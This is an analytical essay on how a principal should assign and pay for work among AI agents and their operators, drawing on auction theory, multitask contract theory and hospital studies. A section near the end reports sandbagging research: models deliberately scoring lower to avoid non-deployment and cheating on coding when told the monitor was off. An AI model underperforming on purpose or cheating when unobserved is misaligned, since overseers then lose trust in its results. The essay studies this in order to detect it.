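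A more serious problem is that companies bid on their chance of acceptance, which may not be their chance of doing the task as intended. If B disguises its failures with costless shortcuts so that 85% of its answers pass, as in the earlier example, its honest score is 0.75 and it beats A without lying. The buyer then gets 0.25 on average instead of 0.40. Chen and colleagues prove that the loss in total value is at most proportional to the size of the errors in the buyer's evaluation and the companies' predictions, which is reassuring only if those errors are small.

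Honest bidding is also exactly optimal only if rivals' bids contain no information about a company's own chance of acceptance. Models often fail on the same tasks, so a rival's low score may mean the task is harder than it looks. If learning the highest rival score would change a company's estimate of its own chance by at most δ, the company can gain at most Vδ from a false bid, where V is the task's value. For δ = 0.05, that is 5% of the task's value.

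Chen and colleagues compared the auction with five conventional routers on six sets of questions, using records from 11 older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. They measured average quality across a range of costs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The auction did best on all six sets, but it beat the best conventional router by only 0.0003 to 0.03. The bids came from small programs trained to predict each model's accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that the auction assigns work well when bids are sincere, but it did not test whether real companies would bid sincerely.

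### When the wording of a prompt changes the bid

Auction theory assumes that each bidder has a fixed value for winning, regardless of how the buyer words the invitation. A language model may not have one, since Gabison and Xian reported that a model's behaviour can change with the wording of a prompt. If A's score is 0.60 under one wording and 0.35 under another, the task goes to B under the second wording, and total value falls by 0.20 even though no agent has lied.

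The objection applies not only to noisy bids but also to the revelation principle, a result economists often rely on. According to this principle, a simple mechanism that asks agents directly and makes honesty worthwhile can achieve whatever a more complicated one can. The proof assumes that an agent has the same goals under both mechanisms. For a language model, the description of the mechanism is part of the prompt, so changing the payment rule might also change the model's goals. Two rules that should give the same result in theory could then give different ones.

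How much this matters depends on what the wording changes. If it only shifts the model's estimate of its chance of success, the bid is inaccurate, but Chen and colleagues' limit on the loss still applies. If one wording makes the model try to win the job and another makes it try to be accurate, the model has no single true value to report, so the proof that truthful bidding is the best strategy doesn't apply. Some models may be stable enough for this not to matter. In Malenfant's game, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the stated payoffs almost exactly, while Fable often prioritized protecting its partner. The principal has to test each model with several wordings of the same auction.

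The objection is much weaker when the bidder is a company. The company receives the payments, bears the penalties and has a fairly stable interest in profit. It doesn't have to ask its model for a bid, since an ordinary program can calculate one from the model's costs and past success rates. The model's sensitivity to wording then affects how reliably it does the task, not what the company prefers. If A succeeds 90% of the time with one wording of a task and 70% with another, and the principal uses both equally often, the company can base its bid on 80%.

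Part of the objection still applies if the company lets a model do the bidding, because the company then has the same problem with its own agent. Companies can also have ordinary commercial reasons not to bid honestly. A company might take a loss on one task to win a customer, and two companies that resell the same model might agree not to compete.

The objection fully applies when a coordinating agent takes bids from sub-agents inside one firm. The sub-agents keep no money and pay no penalties, so a payoff described in the prompt is only another instruction. The firm is better off relying on facts it can verify without asking the sub-agents. In the contract review, a program could have sent any contract that raised a policy question to the one delegate able to open the policies.

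## Grouping tasks into jobs

Tasks compete for an agent's attention, so it matters which ones the principal assigns to the same agent. In the running example, a bonus for passing tests on routine tasks drew A's effort away from hard tasks that nobody could judge in time. Under the best allocation, B has only routine tasks, so the principal can offer B the bonus and pay A a fixed fee.

Difficulty and measurability often don't coincide like this. If a program can check half of the hard tasks, A's job contains both measured and unmeasured work. The principal could separate the two kinds of work by swapping tasks between the agents, but each swap away from the best allocation reduces the number of successes by 0.27. Swapping is worthwhile only if the better incentives add more successes than the swaps lose.

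### Separate jobs for measured and unmeasured work

Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting the easily measured tasks in one job with strong rewards and the others in another job with weak ones.

Suppose a firm has two bug fixes that tests can check and two design tasks whose quality nobody can measure. It divides them between two identical agents. Each agent's operator willingly supplies 2 units of attention for a fixed fee, and supplying T units costs it ½(T − 2)². A unit of attention is worth 1 on a bug fix. On each design task, the first unit is worth 2 and any more is worth nothing. (The numbers are invented.)

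| Jobs and pay | Value of bug fixes | Value of design work | Cost of extra effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task of each kind per agent, fixed fees | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| One task of each kind per agent, bonus of 1 per unit on bug fixes | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| One agent fixes bugs for the bonus, the other designs for a fixed fee | 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 6.5 |

When each agent works on both bugs and design, the firm must choose between a bonus for the bug work, which leads agents to neglect design, and a fixed fee, which gives them no reason to put extra effort into bugs. If the firm assigns the two tasks to different agents, it can pay the bonus without harming the design work.

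In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formal result, the principal can measure some tasks more accurately than others. As with the building contractor, every task in a job must pay the same rate for attention. That rate must equal the agent's marginal cost of effort, which is higher for an agent with more work. But a high rate on a noisy measure exposes the agent to a lot of risk. The tasks that are harder to measure should therefore go to the agent with less work and a lower rate.

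For example, suppose two tasks each have an error variance of 0.1 and need 2 units of attention, while two others each have a variance of 1 and need 1 unit. A total of T units costs an agent ½T², so its pay rate must be T. With risk aversion of 1, the cost of risk is half the square of the pay rate, multiplied by the job's total error variance.

| | Separate jobs | Mixed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and pay rate of the two agents | 4 and 2 | 3 and 3 |
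| Cost of effort | 10 | 9 |
| Cost of risk | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Total cost | 15.6 | 18.9 |

Separation makes the workloads unequal, which adds 1 to the cost of effort, but it saves 4.3 in risk. If every task needed 1.5 units, both agents would have the same rate under either grouping, and the two totals would be equal. If the noisier tasks had a variance of only 0.2, mixing would have a lower total than separation, 11.7 against 12.4. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that the need to even out workloads can reverse their result. They also note that a firm can't always separate tasks, since a worker who produces quickly also decides how much care to take.

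A large AI company may care little about risk, and the saving in the second example would then disappear. The first example involves no risk, so for AI operators the case for separate jobs is stronger when some work can't be measured than when it can only be measured noisily.

In the same model, two agents should never share responsibility for a task, because both would then bear the risk from its noisy measure. However, Corts (2007), in *Teams versus individual accountability*, finds that when multitask problems are severe or risk matters little, joint accountability can be best, and sometimes several agents should share the poorly measured tasks.

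### When one agent is cheaper to motivate than two

The case for mixing is strongest when the principal sees only whether a whole project succeeds. *Optimal Task Assignments* (Balmaceda, 2014) compares one agent who does every task with specialists who do one each. The principal can pay a bonus for success but can't fine anyone for failure, a restriction economists call limited liability.

Suppose a two-task project is worth 1 if it succeeds, and careful work costs 0.06 per task. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the chances of success when agents do none, one or both of the tasks carefully. If each task goes to a different specialist, each works carefully only for a bonus of at least 0.06/(p₂ − p₁), so the principal has to pay that bonus twice. If one agent does both tasks, the principal pays a single bonus, which needs to be only the larger of 0.06/(p₂ − p₁) and 0.12/(p₂ − p₀).

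| How the tasks combine | p₀, p₁, p₂ | Bonus for one agent | Total bonus for two specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each matters more if the other is done well | 20%, 30%, 80% | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Independent | 20%, 50%, 80% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Each matters less if the other is done well | 20%, 60%, 80% | 0.30 | 0.60 |

With independent tasks, the principal keeps 0.64 on average if it hires one agent and 0.48 if it hires two. A single agent loses the same bonus whichever task it neglects, so one bonus motivates it to work on both.

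Balmaceda finds an exception when the tasks reinforce each other and success is worth too little to justify careful work on all of them. In the top row, one agent with both tasks does neither carefully if the bonus is below 0.20 and both carefully if it is above 0.20, so only a specialist can be motivated to do exactly one task carefully.

But a principal would never want that in this example. A specialist would need a bonus of 0.60 to raise the chance of success to 30%, while a single agent would do both tasks for 0.20 and raise it to 80%. The same holds for any number of interchangeable tasks that reinforce each other, because the bonuses needed for any group of specialists would together be enough to get one agent to do every task. The exception would matter if the principal itself bore some of the cost of effort, for instance by supplying the computation.

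The saving from using one agent depends on limited liability. If operators post deposits and pay penalties for failure, as in the reverse auction for language models, the principal can recover the excess pay from specialists, who then need not cost more than a single agent.

Combining tasks also limits how finely the principal can tune incentives. Balmaceda (2011), in *Job Design and Incentives*, argues for narrow jobs using a model in which workers learn on the job which tasks raise their measured performance most. A single bonus rate applies to every task in a job. If the best rates for two tasks are 0.9 and 0.1, a combined job may get about 0.5, which is too low for the first task and too high for the second. Narrow jobs allow a separate rate for each task, but the firm has to guarantee every additional worker a minimum payment. Narrow jobs are best when this minimum is low, as it is for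 a firm that can start another copy of an AI agent without a minimum fee.

The theories also differ on tasks that compete strongly for attention. According to Balmaceda, Hideshi Itoh found that strong competition favours specialists in Holmstrom and Milgrom's framework. In Balmaceda's own model, it favours broad jobs. Workers in that model have useful information about where effort counts, so moving effort between tasks can be valuable. Balmaceda also finds that workers who care about doing good work can be trusted with broader jobs, because they are less inclined to game the measure.

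Broad jobs create another problem when some tasks are hard and the principal sees only total output. *Too Few Cooks Spoil the Broth* (Ratto and Schnedler, 2008) studies a manager who cares how workers divide their effort but sees only the result. A lone worker shifts effort from the hardest task to the easiest because this is a less demanding way to produce the required output. Dividing the tasks between two workers can restore the division of effort that the manager wants.

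### Paying only for success on both tasks

If one agent must do both an easy and a hard task, the principal can change how it rewards the agent. MacDonald and Marx (2001), in *Adverse Specialization*, analyse activities that compete for the agent's effort but are worth more to the principal together. They find that the principal must reserve large rewards for success in several activities, so that the agent treats them as complements.

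Suppose a project is worth 1 only if both of its tasks succeed. Careful work raises each task's chance of success from 30% to 90%. It costs the agent 0.05 on the easier task alone, 0.15 on the harder task alone, and 0.30 on both, since attention is limited. If the agent receives a bonus of 0.20 for each task that succeeds, careful work on the easier task raises its expected bonus by 0.12 and costs 0.05. Working carefully on the harder task as well would add another 0.12 but cost another 0.25, so the agent neglects the harder task.

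| Bonus that secures careful work on both | Average payment |
|---|---|
| The same bonus for each task | 0.75 |
| A separate bonus fitted to each task | 0.60 |
| One bonus, only if both succeed | 0.375 |

The single bonus is cheapest because an agent that neglects the harder task also risks losing the reward for the easier one. The principal doesn't need to know which task the agent finds easier. Balmaceda reports a related result by Christian Laux that, for independent tasks, the best contract pays a bonus only if every task succeeds.

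But the harder task must be within the agent's ability. If careful work raised the chance of success only from 30% to 35%, the bonus would have to be about 5.6 and the average payment 1.75, more than the project is worth. The principal also has to measure both tasks well, since a shortcut on the harder one would earn the whole bonus.

Even a well-designed scheme may not spread effort properly across many tasks. In *Multitask principal-agent problems*, Bond and Gomes (2009) study cases such as a manager overseeing several projects. They find that agents can concentrate their effort too much and take too little risk as a result.

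### Grouping tasks by the talent they need

Some agents work mainly for their reputation. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1998), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, apply this idea to government agencies and find that multiple missions weaken officials' incentives, especially when outsiders don't know exactly which missions an agency is pursuing. Officials have less reason to work hard if good results are weak evidence of their ability. According to Balmaceda's (2011) summary of their argument, specialisation is best when extra tasks weaken the link between performance and perceived ability, and the tasks in a job should require similar talents.

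Suppose outsiders see only an agent's combined output on two tasks. Output on each task equals talent plus effort plus random error, and talent and error each have a variance of 1. If the tasks require the same talent, one more unit of combined output raises outsiders' forecast of future output by 4/6, or 0.67. If they require unrelated talents, it raises the forecast by only 2/4, or 0.50, because random error accounts for more of the variation in combined output. The agent therefore has more reason to work hard when the tasks require the same talent.

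But reputational incentives can be too strong. Kaarbøe and Olsen's *Career Concerns, Monetary Incentives and Job Design* (2004) considers a doctor whose hospital pays per patient treated, while other hospitals learn about the quality of treatment through professional networks. If the doctor works harder on quality to impress those hospitals, the employer may need to pay more per patient to keep effort on quantity and quality in balance. When several doctors share responsibility for both tasks, each has a weaker reputational incentive, which helps if the incentive was too strong but does harm if it was already weak.

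This reasoning applies to AI agent vendors that want future business. A vendor that does one kind of work gives customers a clearer record than one that reports a single success rate across many kinds.

### Separating production from testing

Some tasks conflict directly, because success at one reduces the reward for the other. Balmaceda describes an argument by Dewatripont and Tirole about gathering evidence for and against a decision. If pay depends only on the decision, evidence on one side cancels the benefit of evidence on the other, so no reward can make one agent search hard for both kinds. The principal should therefore use two agents with opposing goals.

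Writing code and looking for faults in it conflict in a similar way. Suppose a firm pays V for code with no reported faults and b for each fault that someone reports. An agent with both jobs gains b − V by reporting the first fault in its own code. If b is less than V, it does better to hide the fault, and if b is more than V, it can profit by writing faulty code. With separate agents, the writer loses V and the tester gains b, so the writer has a reason to avoid faults and the tester has a reason to find them. The conflict returns if one vendor collects both payments. Safety checks should also go to a separate agent, because an operator paid only for finished tasks loses income whenever its agent stops one.

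This argument is about incentives. None of the job-design studies compares one AI agent that writes and tests code with two agents that do one job each, so they don't measure the benefit of separating the jobs. Kim and colleagues found that language models often choose the same wrong answer, which suggests that a separate tester may also miss the same errors as the writer.

The principal also has to make sure that the checkers do their work. In Ichihashi, Li and Zou (2024), *Managing Information Production in Teams*, agents investigate related yes-or-no questions, and the principal pays them when their reports agree. An agent that guesses agrees with its neighbour half the time. If honest work produces agreement with probability q and costs c, the bonus must be at least

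c/(q − ½).

When two agents investigate the same question, q is 1 and the average payment is 2c. When the questions are less similar and q is 0.8, the bonus rises to 3.33c and the average payment to 2.67c. The principal therefore has to weigh the lower cost of checking similar tasks against how much more it would learn from varied ones.

Ichihashi and colleagues recommend a chain, in which the principal rewards the first agent for matching something the principal already knows, and each later agent for matching the previous agent's report. The first agent then has a reason to work whatever the others do, which gives the second a reason to work, and so on. If the principal rewarded each agent for matching both neighbours, they might all guess. The principal can keep the tasks varied nearly all the time and still motivate everyone by occasionally and secretly assigning one agent to check another.

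Shared mistakes weaken this method too. If two language models that skip the work still agree 70% of the time, the bonus for q = 0.8 rises from 3.33c to 10c.

### Computing who works on what

A principal with many agents and projects also has to search through a huge number of possible assignments. In the model of Alon, Castiglioni and colleagues (*Multi-Project Contracts*, 2025), several agents can join the same project, but each agent can join at most one. Ten agents and five projects already allow about 60 million assignments, counting those that leave agents out.

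Each agent receives a payment if its project succeeds. To make the agent work, this payment must be at least its cost divided by the amount it adds to the project's chance of success. This makes large teams expensive. In the earlier example, the hard task is worth 1, A has an 80% chance of success at a cost of 0.20, and B has a 50% chance at a cost of 0.10. If only one of them needs to succeed and their failures are independent, together they succeed 90% of the time. But A adds only 40 percentage points to B's chance and B adds only 10 to A's, so A needs a payment of 0.50 and B needs 1.00. The principal would lose 0.45 on average. If it gave them separate projects, it would gain an average of 0.60 from A and 0.40 from B.

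The best assignment is generally too hard to compute exactly for large problems. Alon and colleagues give an algorithm that guarantees at least a fixed fraction of the best possible profit. Its running time grows only moderately with the size of the problem. It works for a broad class of projects in which agents don't reinforce one another, including those where each extra agent adds less than the one before. The algorithm separates projects where one agent contributes a large share of the success from projects where nobody does, computes an assignment for each group, and keeps the more profitable assignment.

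For projects with a dominant agent, the proof guarantees only 1/129 of their share of the best profit in the worst case, though the algorithm may do much better on ordinary problems. Alon and colleagues cite earlier results showing that no fast algorithm can guarantee more than about 70% of the best profit when agents have diminishing returns and the algorithm can only look up one team's success rate at a time. For the broader class, the limit is about 88%, even if the algorithm can also look up which team is best at given prices. When agents reinforce one another, as in projects where every step must succeed, strong impossibility results hold even for a single project.

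*Fair Contracts* (Castiglioni, Chen and Li, 2025) lets one agent hold several tasks but requires that no agent prefer another's tasks and pay to its own. The pay for one task can make another agent envious, so the principal has to consider all the assignments together. Without this requirement, the principal could solve the problem easily by giving each task to whichever agent yields the most profit on it.

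In the example with one hard task, the principal would like to pay A 0.25 for success and keep 0.60 on average. B would envy A, because B needs only 0.20 to make the work worthwhile. The only fair solution is to give B the task, which leaves the principal with 0.40. In other cases the loss can be an arbitrarily large share of the profit, even with one task and two agents.

Fair contracts always exist, and a computer can find one quickly by giving each task to the agent willing to do it for the smallest share of its value. Finding the most profitable one is harder:

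| Size of the problem | What a fast algorithm can achieve |
|---|---|
| Any number of agents and tasks | No guarantee of any fixed fraction of the best fair profit |
| Three agents, any number of tasks | No guarantee above 40% of the best fair profit |
| A fixed number of agents, with slightly relaxed fairness | A profit within any chosen margin of the best fully fair profit |
| A fixed number of tasks | The exact best fair contract |

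*The limits in the first two rows rest on the standard assumption that certain problems have no fast solution.*

One relaxed rule allows an agent to envy another if removing a single task from the other agent's set would end the envy. This rule would let A keep the hard task in the example. In the worst case, the ratio of unrestricted profit to profit under this rule grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of agents, but no faster than its square.

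In both models, the principal sees whether each task or project succeeded, so neither shows how to group work whose success nobody can measure.

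## Assignments as rewards and burdens over time

A principal usually assigns work more than once. If it gives next month's hard tasks to whichever agent did best on them this month, and agents would rather avoid hard tasks, it penalizes that agent for doing well.

Suppose both operators in the running example are paid the same for every task, but a hard task costs A's operator 0.20 in computation and a routine one only 0.05 (invented figures). Under the best allocation, A gets all ten hard tasks in every batch. If its operator lets A's success rate on them fall from 80% to 50% for one batch, the principal loses three expected successes in that batch and may conclude that B should have the hard tasks. After that switch, expected successes per batch are 14.8 instead of 17.5, a loss of 2.7, while A's operator saves 1.5 per batch. A principal who trusts results over claims will be misled, because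 A's failures are real, unlike a false statement of ability in a bid.

If the principal can set prices, it can make A's operator indifferent between hard and routine tasks by paying 0.15 more for a hard one. Most research on this problem concerns workers on fixed wages, for whom the next assignment is the main reward or punishment.

### Failing at the tasks one dislikes

*Strategic Shirking* (DeVaro and Gürtler, 2016) models workers who do too well at tasks they like and too badly at tasks they dislike, in order to influence which tasks they get next. A firm that expects this may do best by committing to give everyone a mixture of tasks in future, even if specialists would produce more. In the running example, an even split yields 16.15 successes, which is 1.35 fewer than the best allocation but 1.35 more than the principal gets after A's operator has misled it.

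The promise has to be credible, and a firm that discovers how good A is at hard tasks will want to break it. DeVaro and Gürtler find that firms have more trouble committing when future product prices are uncertain. *Strategic shirking in competitive labor markets* (DeVaro and Gürtler, 2020), a later model of promotions, shows that workers underperform on some tasks to improve their chances only if some employers learn more about their ability than others, for instance because the current employer sees results that its rivals don't. Similarly, an AI operator that failed on purpose would risk losing other business if every customer could see its results.

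### Keeping a worker on the task until it goes well

In *Task assignment as dynamic incentives*, Ji and Vong (2025, revised March 2026) look for the best rule for assigning work when the manager can't pay for results. The manager has one unpleasant task and several identical workers. Each period, one worker gets the task, and the manager can't see whether that worker works or shirks. Working produces a good result with probability p, and shirking with a lower probability q. A worker who shirks gains s immediately. Every worker without the task gets r, the value of time off. Each period counts δ times as much as the one before it.

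Let U(good) and U(bad) be the worker's average payoff per period after a good and a bad result. Shirking is worth (1 − δ)s when spread over all periods in the same way. Working raises the chance of a good result by p − q, which is worth δ(p − q) times the difference between the two future payoffs. The worker therefore works only if

U(good) − U(bad) ≥ (1 − δ)s / (δ(p − q)).

With δ = 0.9, s = 1, p = 0.9 and q = 0.4, the right-hand side is 0.1/0.45, or about 0.22. A good result has to raise the worker's average payoff over later periods by at least that much.

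The manager can create this difference only by changing future workloads, and relief for one worker is work for another. Ji and Vong's best rule is a rotation:

1. After a bad result, the same worker keeps the task.
2. After a good result, the worker gets relief until each of the others has had the task and produced a good result.

They prove that if any rule can get every assigned worker to work, this one can. The rule ignores workers' overall records and never compares one worker with another, because other workers' results contain no information about whether this worker tried.

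Whether the rotation succeeds depends on how much the workers value time off and how long the relief lasts. Ji and Vong's formulas give these figures for the example:

| Number of workers | U(good) − U(bad), as a share of r | Smallest r that motivates work |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.8% | 3.8 |
| 3 | 7.7% | 2.9 |
| 5 | 9.3% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 2.1 |

With two workers, a period off must be worth nearly four times the gain from shirking. In a larger group, time off lasts longer, so each period of it can be worth less, but the benefit of adding workers soon levels off.

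This rule gives identical workers unequal loads. With three workers and the same numbers, the one who has the task can expect 37% of the future work, counting near periods more heavily than distant ones. The next in line can expect 33%, and the one who has just finished can expect 30%, even if their records are identical. The manager could treat them more equally by drawing the next worker at random from those who are off. But a worker who had just succeeded might then get the task back almost immediately, which makes success less rewarding. The manager can treat workers more equally when the temptation to shirk is weak, but must use the fixed order when it is strong. The inequality is only in timing, since each of the three does a third of the work over a very long run.

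Ji and Vong also find that better monitoring of effort can weaken incentives. In their model, better monitoring means a higher p, so real work more often shows up as a good result. A worker who tries is then more likely to earn relief, but so are the others, so the task returns to that worker sooner. With two workers and r equal to 10, raising p from 0.8 to 1 lowers the difference between U(good) and U(bad) from 0.65 to 0.53. The difference required for work also falls, from 0.28 to 0.19, but by less, so the margin shrinks slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34.

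Even if the margin shrinks, raising p never makes a working rotation fail in this model, so a principal has no reason here to prefer a less reliable agent. The condition for the rotation to work can be rearranged as s ≤ U(bad) × (p − q)/p, where s is the gain from shirking and q is the chance that shirking passes for work. Both factors on the right rise with p. In the example, the largest gain from shirking that the rotation can overcome rises from 2.3 to 2.8. Lowering q also increases the margin, and it leaves the inequality between workers unchanged.

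For a task that workers want, the rule reverses, so a worker keeps the task after a good result and loses it after a bad one. A worker who loses it gets it back only after every other worker has had it and produced a bad result. Better monitoring of effort now increases the margin too, because a worker who tries keeps the task longer and one who loses it waits longer to get it back.

Ji and Vong offer a theory without data, and two of its assumptions often don't hold. The first is that every worker can succeed. They acknowledge that a manager who suspects a worker is incapable may not want to leave the task with that worker after a failure, which makes the threat of doing so ineffective. The second is that the manager assigns one task at a time. If the manager assigns a pleasant and an unpleasant task together in every period, no single rule is best for all values of p, q, r, s and δ.

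Unequal ability causes a further problem. *Clerks* (Eliaz, Fershtman and Frug, 2024) models workers on fixed wages who can hold back a finished task to postpone the next one, and only the worker knows when the task is finished. With one desk and two workers of different speeds, output would be highest if the faster one always worked, but that worker would then have no reason to hand anything in. If taking turns would get both workers to hand in their work, the best rule lets the faster worker rest after some tasks and gives that worker another task immediately after the others. An unpaid A would likewise need some batches without hard tasks.

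### Doctors who keep patients longer

Hospitals provide the clearest evidence that people do this. *Teamwork and Moral Hazard among Emergency Department Physicians* (Chan, 2014) analysed 380,699 visits over six years to the emergency department of a large academic hospital. The department had two areas, each usually staffed by two doctors. In one area, the doctors always divided arriving patients between themselves. In the other, a triage nurse assigned each patient to a doctor until March 2010, when the doctors there also began dividing patients themselves. Most of the doctors worked in both areas, so Chan could compare the same people under both systems.

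Patients' stays were 11–15% shorter, or 20 to 25 minutes, when the doctors divided the work themselves. Stanford Health Policy's *Increasing efficiency in the ER though teamwork among physicians* gives the same range for the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*. Chan attributes nearly all of the difference to "foot-dragging". The nurse could see how many patients each doctor had but not how much attention those patients needed, so a doctor who delayed a discharge looked busy and was less likely to get the next patient.

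To test this, Chan used the number of people in the waiting room, because a doctor gains more by delaying a discharge when a new patient is likely to follow. Under nurse assignment, each extra person waiting lengthened stays by 0.6%, even after Chan controlled for the work that reached the area. When the doctors divided the patients among themselves, the number of people waiting had no such effect.

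The delays also depended on whether a colleague was nearby to see them. Under nurse assignment, the effect of expected work was about five times as large when a doctor had no colleague in the same area. The effect disappeared when a doctor was the only one in the department, because every patient would come to that doctor sooner or later. If crowding alone had slowed the doctors, a doctor working alone should have been slower as well.

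Chan found no significant differences in deaths, hospital admissions, return visits or costs. The estimate for deaths is imprecise, since the study could rule out only increases larger than 0.8 percentage points on a base of 2%. Only one area of one hospital switched, and only once, so the 11–15% estimate depends on the two areas otherwise following similar trends. The evidence from the waiting room doesn't depend on that comparison alone, so the motive is more certain than the size of the total effect.

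In Chan's model, the nurse does better by committing to give less weight to how many patients each doctor has, even though that number is informative. If she ignored it completely, nobody would gain by delaying a discharge, but she would sometimes send a patient to the busier doctor. Haemek, an Israeli hospital, chose to ignore occupancy completely. Eliaz and colleagues recount that its emergency room used to send patients to whichever ward had a free bed, and that managers suspected the wards of keeping recovered patients to stay full. The hospital began assigning patients to wards in a fixed order, regardless of free beds. Within two months, the average stay fell from five days to about four. This is a before-and-after comparison at a single hospital, but it fits Chan's findings.

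Eliaz and colleagues show that a fixed order eliminates delay when tasks take long enough for the waiting workers to get a decent rest. When everyone is fast, a worker who hands in a task soon gets another, so some delay is unavoidable. A group of mediocre workers can then produce more than a slightly smaller group of very fast ones.

Letting the workers divide the tasks helped in Chan's hospital because they knew more than the nurse about one another's workload. But Ibanez and colleagues found that radiologists who could choose their own cases became slower, because they spent time choosing and favoured quick cases. Avoiding new work is not always wasteful. In a second study, *The Efficiency of Slacking Off*, Chan found that emergency doctors accept fewer patients near the end of a shift, and spend less time and more of the hospital's money on those they do accept. He concludes that the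 doctors turn away roughly as many patients as they should, given their wish to leave on time.

### A boss with a reason to misassign

The principal may have its own motive for assigning work badly. Prendergast's *The Economics of Wild Goose Chases* (2012) begins with seven studies in which workers were less likely to have performance pay when a supervisor controlled what they did. His explanation is that workers who are paid bonuses can't trust the supervisor's choice of task.

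Suppose a worker gets 30% of any output that the firm can measure. A measured task is worth 0.9 and an unmeasured one 0.7. The boss keeps 0.63 from the first and 0.70 from the second, so the boss assigns the unmeasured task and the worker gets no bonus. A worker who expects this won't put in the effort that would have made either task productive.

In Prendergast's main model, the worker first decides whether to make an effort that is useful on any task, such as learning the business. The boss then sees how valuable each available task would be and picks one. There are n measured and n unmeasured tasks, and their values are random numbers between 0 and 1. With perfect measurement of the measured tasks, his formulas give these limits:

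| Tasks of each kind | Effort is worthwhile if it costs less than | A bonus can secure effort only if it costs at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.017 |

As the boss gets more tasks to choose from, effort becomes more valuable but harder to motivate. With many options, the best measured task and the best unmeasured one are worth almost the same, so even a small bonus can change the boss's choice. The boss can make effort easier to motivate by giving up some discretion. With ten tasks of each kind, committing to choose between one of each, picked at random, raises the last figure from 0.017 to 0.083.

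The result is less general than it appears in the table. When effort is easy to exert and measure, adding a few options makes workers easier to motivate, because the boss finds better tasks. If task values have no upper limit, incentives can still work with any number of options. The problem comes from having many tasks per worker, so a firm whose tasks and workers grow together avoids it. The seven studies show only a correlation, which could also arise because firms delegate to workers who know more than their bosses.

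Prendergast's argument also applies to AI operators. An operator might spend money adapting its agent to a firm's code because the firm has promised a bonus for bug fixes that pass tests. If the firm can then assign the agent to design work that nobody measures, the operator may never recover the cost. A bonus for measured work is therefore more credible if the contract also specifies what share of the agent's work the firm will measure.

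### What carries over to AI agents

*Teaming Up with AI* (2026) discusses whether AI shares the human motive to avoid effort, and mentions AI agents that hid their true abilities to avoid a user's goal. An agent has no stake in its future workload if it processes each task separately, keeps no memory of it and gains nothing from being idle. But the company that pays for the agent's computation does have a stake, and the theory applies to that company whenever a hard task costs more than an easy one and pays the same.

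Rotation suits operators only to a limited extent. If A and B took turns at the hard tasks, every second batch would have the worst allocation, so pricing the tasks correctly is better when the principal can do it. Rotation also rewards operators for anything that looks like a good result. If an operator saves s by letting its agent take a shortcut that passes 70% of the time, q rises from 0.4 to 0.7, and the required difference between U(good) and U(bad) rises from 0.22 to 0.56. Leaving an agent on a task until it passes could make this worse, since agents in Gui's experiments tended to search for the answer when they got stuck.

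Training can also give a model a stake in later tasks. Suppose a training program gives an agent a first task that it is certain to pass if it tries. If it passes, ten hard tasks follow, and if it fails, ten routine ones. At B's success rates, an agent that passes averages 1 + 5 = 6 successes in total, and one that fails averages 9.5. If the program rewards the total, it favours agents that fail the first task. Scoring each task separately would remove this effect, and so would counting each hard success as at least 1.7 routine ones. A prompt that tells an agent to complete as many tasks as possible might have the same effect as rewarding the total, if the agent knows how its results affect later tasks.

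### Models that underperform on purpose

Some models score lower when they learn that a high score will have unwelcome results, a behaviour that researchers call sandbagging. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review of claims about scheming by AI, describes one such test. Researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly. The model scored lower than it did without that condition, and its written reasoning mentioned the need to underperform.

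Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in *Propensities Please* and found none that reliably hid its aims from overseers without preparation. They then instructed one model to pursue a high test score only when nobody was checking. It cheated on 16% of coding attempts when told the monitor was off, and on 58% after further training made that claim more believable. It never cheated when told the monitor was on. A model's conduct can therefore depend on the consequences it expects, although this experiment measured cheating rather than underperformance.

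The results of such tests also depend on how the prompt is worded. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) argues that hand-written prompts can miss much of a model's tendency to underperform, because the behaviour is highly sensitive to the prompt. A low rate of underperformance in one test is therefore weak evidence about how the model will behave under other instructions.

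Deliberate failure may be hard to recognise from the answers. A person who knows the right answers and avoids them can score below chance on a multiple-choice test, which reveals the pretence. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports a pilot study that looked for this in small models told to underperform. None of its 12 combinations showed scores significantly below chance. One model, Llama-3-8B, had instead begun to favour certain answer positions. Because the models were directly instructed to underperform, the pilot cannot show what a model does when it only expects bad consequences.

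None of these studies tests whether an AI agent underperforms to avoid hard assignments, and a brief search found no study that does. In the mathematics test, a high score led to the loss of deployment, which conflicted with a goal the researchers had supplied. An agent would avoid more hard work only if it had some reason to, and a prompt could supply that reason. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the stated payoffs almost exactly in Malenfant's game, so it might well deliberately fail an easy task if its instructions deducted points for the hard tasks that would follow.

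A principal could check its own agents by giving them the same tasks under two sets of instructions. In one set, it would tell them that good results lead to harder work, and in the other, that chance decides the next assignment. If an agent did worse under the first set, the principal should stop using that agent's everyday results to decide how much hard work to give it.

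## What moving work does to other agents and to safety

A principal who moves a hard task from B to A can affect more than those two agents' success rates. Agents that share a result may each leave the careful work to the other, and people who check a reliable agent may stop looking closely.

### Sharing the work and the credit

In the running example, every task belongs to one agent, so each operator's pay can depend on its own results. This is not possible if the principal splits a task between A and B and sees only the finished product.

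Suppose agents A and B work on a project worth 8. Each can raise the project's value by 1 with a careful check that costs its operator 0.60, so both checks are worth making. But if the operators split the value equally, each gains only 0.50 from a check it pays 0.60 for, so neither has its agent make the check.

No other division works either. When one agent skips its check, the project is worth 9 instead of 10. Nobody can tell which agent skipped it, so each operator would have to receive at least 0.60 less when the project is worth 9 than when it is worth 10. Together they would have to lose at least 1.20, but the project has lost only 1. Holmstrom (1982) proved a general version of this in *Moral Hazard in Teams*. If the members of a team divide exactly what they produce, and each can adjust its effort in small steps, no division leads all of them to put in the best amount of effort.

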